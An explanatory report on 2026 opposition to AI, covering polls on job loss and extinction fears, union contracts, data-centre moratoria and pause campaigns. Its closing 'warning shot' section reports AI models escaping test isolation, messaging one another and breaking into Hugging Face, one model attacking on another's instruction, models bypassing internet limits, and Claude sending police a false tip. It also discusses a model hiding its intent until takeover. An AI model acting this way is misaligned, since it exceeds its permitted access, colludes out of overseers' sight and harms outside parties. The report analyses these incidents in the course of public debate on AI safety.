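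One way to identify someone's main motive is to ask what would end their opposition. Someone who would accept the technology in return for a secure income probably has an economic motive, while someone who would accept it only with good evidence that it is safe probably fears catastrophe. This test can mislead. Gallego and colleagues suggest that threatened workers may want to keep their jobs, identities and social surroundings, so a worker could refuse the income without fearing catastrophe. Others might demand both the income and the evidence.

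## Who opposes AI today, and for which reason?

About twice as many Americans see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs as see a high risk that it will cause human extinction. Many people have both worries, and most of them have not yet experienced what they fear. Some unions have won enforceable limits on how employers use AI. Campaigners who fear a catastrophe have gained publicity and some powerful allies, but they have not achieved the halt they want.

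### Jobs and extinction in the same survey

ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults about the risks of AI's growth from 9 to 13 October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections. According to ABC's report, carried in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% of human extinction.

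Majorities of every age, party and income group saw a high risk to jobs. Opinion on extinction was more divided, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans calling the risk high.

These figures don't show how likely people think each event is. Someone might call a 5% chance of extinction a high risk because the outcome would be so terrible, but call a 5% chance of mass job losses low. If many people answered like that, the gap between the two expectations is even wider than it looks.

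Another poll found about equal support for government action on the two concerns. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, and "human control" can mean much more than preventing extinction. But the result makes sense if people think a catastrophe is less likely than job losses and just as important to prevent.

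Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, was one of the people surveyed who feared both job losses and catastrophe. He told a reporter that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, and he pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

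CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. The public therefore can't be neatly divided into people who fear for their wages and people who fear for their lives.

The number of people who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the survey question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A survey for Politico, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), asked respondents to choose a level of risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll for the magazine The Argument that asked whether extinction was likely. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative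 about AI than Western Europeans* asked people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list.

| Poll | People surveyed | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, in The Blaze, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk of it | 37% |
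| ABC News and partners, in The Pulse of NH, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, in Jain, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | Adults in several Western countries | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 9–16% |

The Quinnipiac figure is the least informative, because people can say they are concerned about something either because they expect it to happen or because it would be dreadful if it did. The last row is low partly because respondents were choosing among AI and other dangers, and between 53% and 65% of people in each country chose nuclear war. The three polls in between are probably the best guide. They suggest that between a quarter and slightly more than a third of Americans take the possibility of extinction seriously.

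Polls about jobs agree more closely. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), 71% of Americans surveyed in June expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. In Britain, 57% expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*.

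Fewer people are worried about their own households. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026) describes a June poll in which 53% were worried that AI could put them or someone they lived with out of work. In April 2025, most workers polled for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did not think their own jobs would disappear. People may have become more worried about their own jobs since then, but the two polls asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend.

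### Worry and votes

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, including 25% who did not list AI among their two most important issues. The remaining 2% or so made up only about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, while 6% of voters in general put AI in their top two. The figures are rounded, so the real difference may be a little larger, but believing in the danger seems to have had very little effect on people's priorities.

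Jain and his colleagues think the danger remains theoretical to voters who see no effect on their own lives. Another explanation is that one vote is very unlikely to prevent a global disaster. Some people may also tell a pollster that extinction is likely without believing it firmly enough to act on it.

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that by the autumn, 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote. This put AI eleventh out of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%. Pew let people call as many issues very important as they liked, so the result is not evidence that interest in AI had risen sevenfold since June.

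Voters had stronger views about data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. In the same Pew survey, 61% disliked political leaders who supported building them nearby, and 8% liked them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, though not the most important issue. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns.

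Much of this opposition concerns the effects of data centers rather than jobs or extinction. In a poll reported in Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows*, half of the opponents cited the drain on resources such as water and energy, another 22% mentioned quality of life, and about a fifth mentioned higher costs. People have complained about power stations and factories for similar reasons, such as pollution, noise or electricity bills.

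But most of the opponents don't know of a data centre near their home. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) found that only 8% did. The CBS exit polls found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were against having a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. For many people, opposing a data centre may be the most practical way to object to AI itself.

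Worry about AI has also begun to follow party lines, as concern about job losses and extinction has grown almost entirely on the left. In 2024 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, by 70% to 58%. By June 2026 Democrats were more likely to expect this, by 75% to 68%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds a similar change on extinction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, but the latest figures are 61% and 44%.

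### How many jobs has AI taken?

The number of jobs already lost to AI is hard to estimate. Reuters notes that its June poll followed AI-related job cuts at a series of large companies. Nichols, in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, cites reports that link tens of thousands of layoffs in media and entertainment to AI and cost-cutting, so AI's share is unclear.

A count of announced layoffs can overstate or understate the jobs lost to AI. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because this sounds better to investors than falling sales. Other companies may use AI instead of replacing people who leave, so young applicants find fewer openings even though nobody is laid off.

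Many people think the losses are already widespread. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research suggests the actual share of jobs lost is smaller. Both can be true, because many people can know about the same layoff, provided that they hear about it and blame AI. For example, if one worker in 800 had lost a job to AI and the losses were spread at random, a young person who knows 200 workers would have about a 22% chance of knowing at least one who had.

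For most people, the economic motive is an expectation of job losses, even if a friend's layoff has made it more vivid. Pew asked about the next 20 years, a longer forecast than some AI researchers make about extinction. The threshers of 1830, by contrast, had already gone through winters without work. Today's closest equivalents include some illustrators and writers, but people who have already lost work to AI are probably a small share of those who tell pollsters they are worried.

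This weakens the contrast between a present economic harm and a future catastrophe, and means opinion could change quickly if large losses occurred. The Argument's poll found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain's team considers the two most exposed to AI.

### What organised workers have won

Hollywood's screenwriters won some of the first detailed limits on AI in a union contract. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike for nearly five months, starting in May 2023. Their dispute was also about pay and the number of writers on each show. Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them when they give them AI-generated material. Writers can use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

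Under the contract's most important rule, AI output does not count as source material, so a writer who turns it into a screenplay keeps the rights of an original author. Without this rule, a producer could have had a chatbot draft a script and then hired a writer to "adapt" it, with lower pay and a lesser credit than for an original script. The union did not win a ban on training AI models on its members' scripts, but it reserved the right to argue that such training was illegal.

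American dockworkers fought over physical machinery, including automated cranes. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. They went back to work after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, and the two sides reached an agreement on automation the following January. Their contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment. The union's president also wanted to ban partly automated equipment, but the contract lets employers introduce some of it if they guarantee jobs alongside it.

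Both unions wanted rules about how employers could use a technology, much as the Nottinghamshire knitters did when they asked for limits on who could work a frame and what it could make. The unions succeeded where the knitters had failed because they could stop work together and had legal contracts to bargain over. Most people who might lose their jobs to AI have no such union. The agreements also expire, and employers can then ask for looser terms.

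### The data centre moratorium and the word "Luddite"

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called for a national moratorium on building data centres for AI. His main argument was about job losses. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* reports that he asked what technology billionaires would do "when people have no jobs". Sanders also wanted to "give democracy a chance to catch up".

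A moratorium on data centres would go much further than a union contract. A contract can stop a studio from using AI to undercut its writers, but the studio can still buy a more powerful model for its accountants. A moratorium would limit the computing power available for all AI, including the systems that worry people who fear extinction. However, it would do little for someone whose employer already uses AI, because existing data centres could keep running.

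Critics immediately called the idea Luddite, and Nichols collects their remarks. A Washington Post editorial said that the ban "would make the Luddites look good". Sanders and Democratic Senate staff had earlier warned in a report that AI could eliminate 100 million American jobs, and a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had dismissed the report as "Luddite legerdemain". Sanders answered that he is not a Luddite.

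Nichols thinks the senator should have accepted the name "Luddite". He describes the Luddites as skilled workers who understood machines and objected to employers imposing them without regard for the people they displaced. He also mentions students who have founded "New Luddite" clubs and artists who use the word with pride. His account is closer to the history than the insult is, but it oversimplifies. For example, he says the croppers resisted power looms, when they were trying to get rid of the shearing frame. He also says little about how well machine-breaking worked, although some English districts went without threshing machines for a decade, which would be useful evidence for a senator who wanted to buy time.

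"Luddite" is an inaccurate description of Sanders's proposal. Most machine breakers accepted some machines and attacked others, whereas Sanders wanted to halt a whole category of construction, though by law and only temporarily. The public was more sympathetic than the editorial writers. In the June 2026 poll that Axios reported, 49% of respondents supported a moratorium on new data centres and 16% opposed one.

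People who fear a catastrophe also dislike being called luddites. At a march in London in early 2026, a man with a master's degree in computational intelligence told a reporter, "I'm not a luddite, but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity."

### Campaigns against a catastrophe

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI used to work mostly in private, as researchers in AI companies or advisers to governments. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this "inside game" with the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, a British institute to test advanced models, and the safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

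In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies did not pause. In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Some of the most eminent AI scientists signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

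PauseAI, founded in 2023, organises protests for a halt to the most advanced models and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In 2025 a few activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike outside AI companies. One of them, Michael Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London because he thought companies could easily ignore a one-day protest.

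Confrontation carries risks for the rest of the movement. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says that a radical group can either bring attention to a cause or discredit everyone associated with it. Her example of the first is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked main roads. The public disliked the protests, but her organisation found that they made home insulation a much more prominent issue and helped moderate groups win policy changes.

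Public opinion is encouraging for these campaigners, though support depends on what they ask for. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. The CBS poll found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely. A temporary halt with a clear condition for ending it is evidently much easier to support than an unlimited one. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% thought development should continue.

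The campaign gained support in Congress in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Sanders announced that he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, would introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). But Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States.

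### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Some critics of AI companies have long suspected that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is already harming. If this were true, workers would have good reason to avoid the groups that issue them.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The researchers then asked how worried they were about different risks.

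The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, so they are less likely to have picked a convenient result from many comparisons.

Their experiments show that one worry need not displace another in a person's mind, at least shortly after reading a headline. This suggests that a union leader need not fear losing her members' attention because the next speaker talks about superintelligence. But newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. Even if the public's other worries remain intact, talk of extinction could take up time that politicians might have spent on unemployment insurance, and a survey can't rule that out.

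### Can the two camps work together?

The London march was an early attempt. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Pull the Plug's founders include Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. The marchers passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports about 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. The march was Britain's largest protest against AI up to that point. PauseAI's previous one had attracted a few dozen people.

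The marchers had very different complaints. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, and three makers of picture books said that AI was copying their work and replacing them. Many marchers mentioned data centres and water. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, admitted that the crowd did not agree on everything but said they had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down".

A joint event with better-known participants has since taken place in the United States. The Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September 2026, attended by nearly 300 people. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that the two men spoke one after the other. Liz Shuler, head of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, and Randi Weingarten, who leads a large teachers' union, also took part. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together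 at D.C. summit*, wrote that AI was "scrambling traditional political alliances".

The practical argument for a coalition between unions and campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction is that each side has something the other needs. Unions have members, money and the ability to stop work. The dockworkers' strike involved about 150 times as many people as the London march at its peak. The extinction campaigners have scientists and former AI company employees who can explain the technology, and a reason to restrain it before it reaches any particular workplace.

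Rogers says that the climate movement's many groups can use different tactics because they agree on a general goal, which is to limit warming. Its campaigners have also connected distant dangers with immediate ones such as traffic fumes. She is less sure that critics of AI could agree on a single goal, but thinks it might be possible if they met regularly. Social Change Lab has found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The issue might suit a coalition, because people worried about present wars and people worried about machines escaping control can both object to such weapons.

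Some people who worry about catastrophe think a mass coalition would be a mistake. The writer Anton Leicht expects simplistic slogans and bad proposals to take over and confuse the policy debate. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, fears that well-informed campaigners would be outnumbered by passionate people who misunderstand the problem. He mentions data centres' water use as something the two sides struggle to agree on. Rogers thinks experts like these underestimate the public.

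A more serious difficulty is that the two groups could stop wanting the same thing. Employers can settle with workers by offering higher pay and guaranteed jobs, as they did with the dockworkers. The Argument's poll found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI caused the problems they feared. A government that offered either could satisfy many people whose main concern was their income, and the remaining campaigners would lose their most powerful partners. Neither policy would satisfy workers who wanted their old jobs back.

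Even if unions never settled, the limits they win might not reduce the danger of a catastrophe. The writers' contract restricts what studios can do with a chatbot, but an AI company can keep training more capable models for other customers. Conversely, if governments stopped companies from building more powerful models, employers could still use today's models to replace illustrators and call-centre staff. A pause would help workers mainly by preventing the further job losses that more powerful models would cause.

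The speakers at the Washington event also disagreed about more than AI. Sanders hoped that the American and Chinese presidents would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced development. Bannon wanted to stop exchanging chips and knowledge with China and to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories, which would not make a treaty easier to reach. He also told the audience, "We're not doomers." The World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) attacked Sanders and the union leaders for sharing a platform with what it called the fascist right.

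Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says that his group welcomes anyone who accepts its proposals, whatever their reasons, and that it must at all costs avoid the kind of partisan division that developed over climate change in the United States. The YouGov figures on liberals and conservatives suggest that this division has already started. But Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control, so a bipartisan campaign could still draw on these shared views.

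A moratorium on data centres is probably the most promising demand the two camps could share. It would slow the growth of AI in general, so neither camp would have to wait for the other's problem to be solved first, and local opponents who care about neither problem would support it too. But developers could build in another country, and the local opponents may be the easiest to satisfy. On the day of the Washington assembly, the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. Semafor reports that technology companies are also looking for ways to make data centres more attractive to their neighbours.

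## Has AI already had a warning shot?

In August 2026 OpenAI called one of its accidents a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. A month earlier, AI models it was testing had escaped from an isolated computer system and broken into another company. The accident injured nobody, and it fits the definition of a warning shot well, although it was arguably not AI's first. Companies have responded to such events by pausing some of their work for days or weeks. Politicians have said a great deal but passed little binding law.

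### Would an incident change anything?

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect an incident to make the danger believable to voters and politicians. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argued that this was too hopeful.

He treated Covid-19 as a test. If governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research on viruses after a pandemic, he reasoned, they would not coordinate on AI. He wrote that campaigners on biological risks had achieved "approximately nothing" despite a valiant effort. By his account, only about half a dozen researchers wanted the virus experiments, whereas AI has enormous economic interests behind it, and the case for expecting a disaster from AI is harder to follow.

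Several readers pointed out that Covid-19 is only one case. Governments acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also acted on some dangers before any disaster, by repairing computers that might have failed at the start of the year 2000, securing Soviet nuclear weapons and tracking asteroids. One of Soares's defenders replied that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. That may be true, but it implies that governments will respond to a warning shot too weakly, not that they will ignore it.

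His main example has also changed, because the United States restricted gain-of-function research in May 2025, less than three years after he wrote. But a response that comes five years after a disaster may be useless for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

Another reader suggested that a warning shot might lead the AI companies to slow down even if governments did nothing. A prediction market set up by one commenter gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The reader's suggestion turned out to be a good guess. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted to the break-in, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,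 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed. The organisers may have started work before the break-in, so it is unclear how much of the support was due to it.

### Do people have to be prepared?

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, thinks an event serves as a warning only to people who already know enough to understand it. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has calculated that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and the people still paying attention disagree about what it shows. She concludes that campaigners should explain the danger now, and she considers it callous to hope for a disaster.

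ChatGPT was the warning shot for Elmore. She knew enough linguistics and computer science to be shocked that a program could hold a conversation, and within months she left her job in another field to campaign.

The best reply to her is that people sometimes react strongly to things they barely understand. The Tokyo housewives who petitioned against hydrogen bombs in 1954 didn't need to understand nuclear strategy to be alarmed by radioactive fish. But fish can be tested for radiation, while the cause of the hospital deaths in her hypothetical would be much harder to identify. Her argument is strongest for accidents whose cause is hard to establish.

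The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects that the idea of a warning shot is circular. People promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot, but they call something a warning shot only if it persuades them. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened several users. Some people found this alarming, but others saw a bug that Microsoft could easily patch, and Sydney became a joke. Failures mild enough to serve as warnings are often easy to laugh off, and each near miss that ends well can make people more relaxed about the next.

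We can avoid this circularity by defining a warning shot by what it demonstrates, and asking separately whether anybody acted on it. People can also say in advance what would change their minds, as OpenAI had done in its Preparedness Framework. The framework promises to "halt further development" if a model reaches a "Critical" level of risk, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that the promise is voluntary. Anthropic had similarly committed to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, five months before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

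The most worrying objection is that there may be no warning before an AI catastrophe that nobody survives. A system capable of taking over might behave well until it was sure to succeed. The usual reply is that companies replace their models every few months, so a model that expected to be retrained might make a clumsy attempt too early. Models' abilities are also uneven, so one might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether anyone would notice. The events of 2026 support this reply, since AI models caused visible trouble while they were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Those events are much weaker evidence about future models, which may be better at avoiding detection.

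### ChatGPT and Claude Mythos

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about 100 million people were using it within two months. The release showed the public how quickly AI was improving, though it involved no accident. Thousands of people then signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause, and several governments founded institutes to test advanced models. A 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced only non-binding declarations.

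The European Union went further and amended its draft AI Act, which now requires the leading developers to have a policy for managing the most serious risks. So binding law followed an event that had harmed nobody, though it regulates development and does not halt it. ChatGPT also spurred competition, somewhat as Sputnik had. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI within two months of the release, and other companies hurried to build rival products.

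The next demonstration was more obviously about danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that only selected organisations could use it. They would look for weaknesses in their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, reports that when Anthropic told an early version to try to break out of an isolated test system, it succeeded and found a way to email a researcher.

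Some people suspected that Mythos' cyber capabilities had been exaggerated. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

Anthropic showed restraint without an accident to prompt it, but it restricted only the model's use, not its development, and the restriction was short. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

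### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July accident happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and got online. To look for answers, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, including material connected with the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI, but none of this improved their scores.

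Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July, even though one of its teams had seen some of the same behaviour in late May. OpenAI later found that the monitoring it has since introduced, which was not in place for these tests, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* includes the suggestion that a convincing event would have to show both impressive technical ability and clear misalignment, meaning that the AI was pursuing something its developers did not want. The models' technical ability is hard to dispute, but the evidence of misalignment is more mixed. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the models were trying to do well at the task it had set. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge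 told Nolan that they had followed their goal in an unexpected way but had not abandoned it. He saw no sign that they were hiding a different goal.

He was speaking the day after OpenAI admitted its part. The company's investigation, published in August, found that some models had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access and passwords for the group. One had doubts about attacking an outside company but went ahead when another told it to. Others recognised the attack was wrong and refused to join. This is stronger evidence of misalignment than was available in July, but it is still far from showing a plot to escape human control.

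The accident showed that a leading developer could lose control of its models for days without knowing it. That is worrying whatever the models were trying to do, even though a sceptic could reasonably say that OpenAI had asked them to hack and removed the restraints, and that they hacked more than it intended.

The break-in was also useful regardless of public opinion, just as engineers learn from an air crash even when everyone already agrees that aircraft should be safe. Afterwards, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack the surrounding computer systems. The rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that accompany the public version of ChatGPT.

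### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model improves by earning rewards for successful work. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the break-in and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Astra was not involved in the break-in, so we can't attribute the whole pause to that accident. The company used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored.

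Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that setting a sensible pace means taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, not imposing a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees companies will give themselves enough time. A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

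The restraint did not last long. OpenAI announced a delay to Astra on 7 August but had released the model publicly by 9 September. On 28 August the company began training another, significantly more powerful model. Two days earlier it had said that its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold. The two statements need not conflict, because they may refer to different stages of training.

A second incident followed on 20 September. A model in training was supposed to find information using only a stored copy of the web, but it got around the restriction and sent questions to a public chatbot. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused all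 training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any work in which they used tools.

That pause ended on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The September incident did less damage than the break-in, yet OpenAI responded with a broader pause. The company had become less tolerant of near misses, which is the opposite of what Gwern would predict. But the two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total and applied to one company, while everyone in the field observed the biologists' seven-month moratorium of 1974.

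A company that stops alone risks losing customers and investors to its competitors. Those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development.

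### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote online that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, his post had more than 125 million views. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million.

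Coxon's resignation, like the cloning of Dolly the sheep, was a trigger event but not a warning shot, because he did not reveal an accident. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried about what competition would lead the companies to do later.

His former colleagues made the claim harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at the company, as saying that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

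Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks the main difference was timing. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, so by September many people were already angry with the industry. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim increasingly plausible because they keep hearing it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea, did not assume that the claim had to be false. Coxon's huge audience is therefore not evidence of whether he was right.

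The accident in July may have mattered as well. Sharma resigned before it happened and before most of the turn against data centres, so comparing Sharma's post with Coxon's cannot separate the effects of the two. Coxon himself mentioned the break-in. In his thread, which appears in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said that warning shots of this kind had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a pace, but he was less hopeful about avoiding a global race.

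Elmore's theory fits fairly well here because the public was prepared, though largely by complaints about electricity and water rather than the lessons on AI risk she recommends.

### A false tip and a $6.3 billion theft

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the impact minimal. In one case in July, a small version of Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam, but the police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

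Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which restricted its own research but did not stop it from training models. The events are a poor example of catastrophe but better evidence that such failures can go unnoticed, since Anthropic, which prided itself on caution, took two months to discover that its model had contacted the police.

Later that month hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. This was by far the largest loss in any of these events, but the hardest to blame on AI. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. After investigating, Binance described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the other steps needed no AI. The tool belonged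 to Binance, so the new element was the company's own use of AI.

If Segal is right, the theft is a warning about giving AI tools access to valuable systems. It is little evidence of whether AI could escape human control, because people planned the crime and used the tool for their own purposes. There is no sign that it led any company or government to restrain AI development. Whether a loss leads to restraint seems to depend less on its size than on whether people can agree on the technology's part in it.

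### What governments did

Most of the political response has consisted of statements and proposals, which are easier to abandon than laws. A company can also end its own pause whenever it likes.

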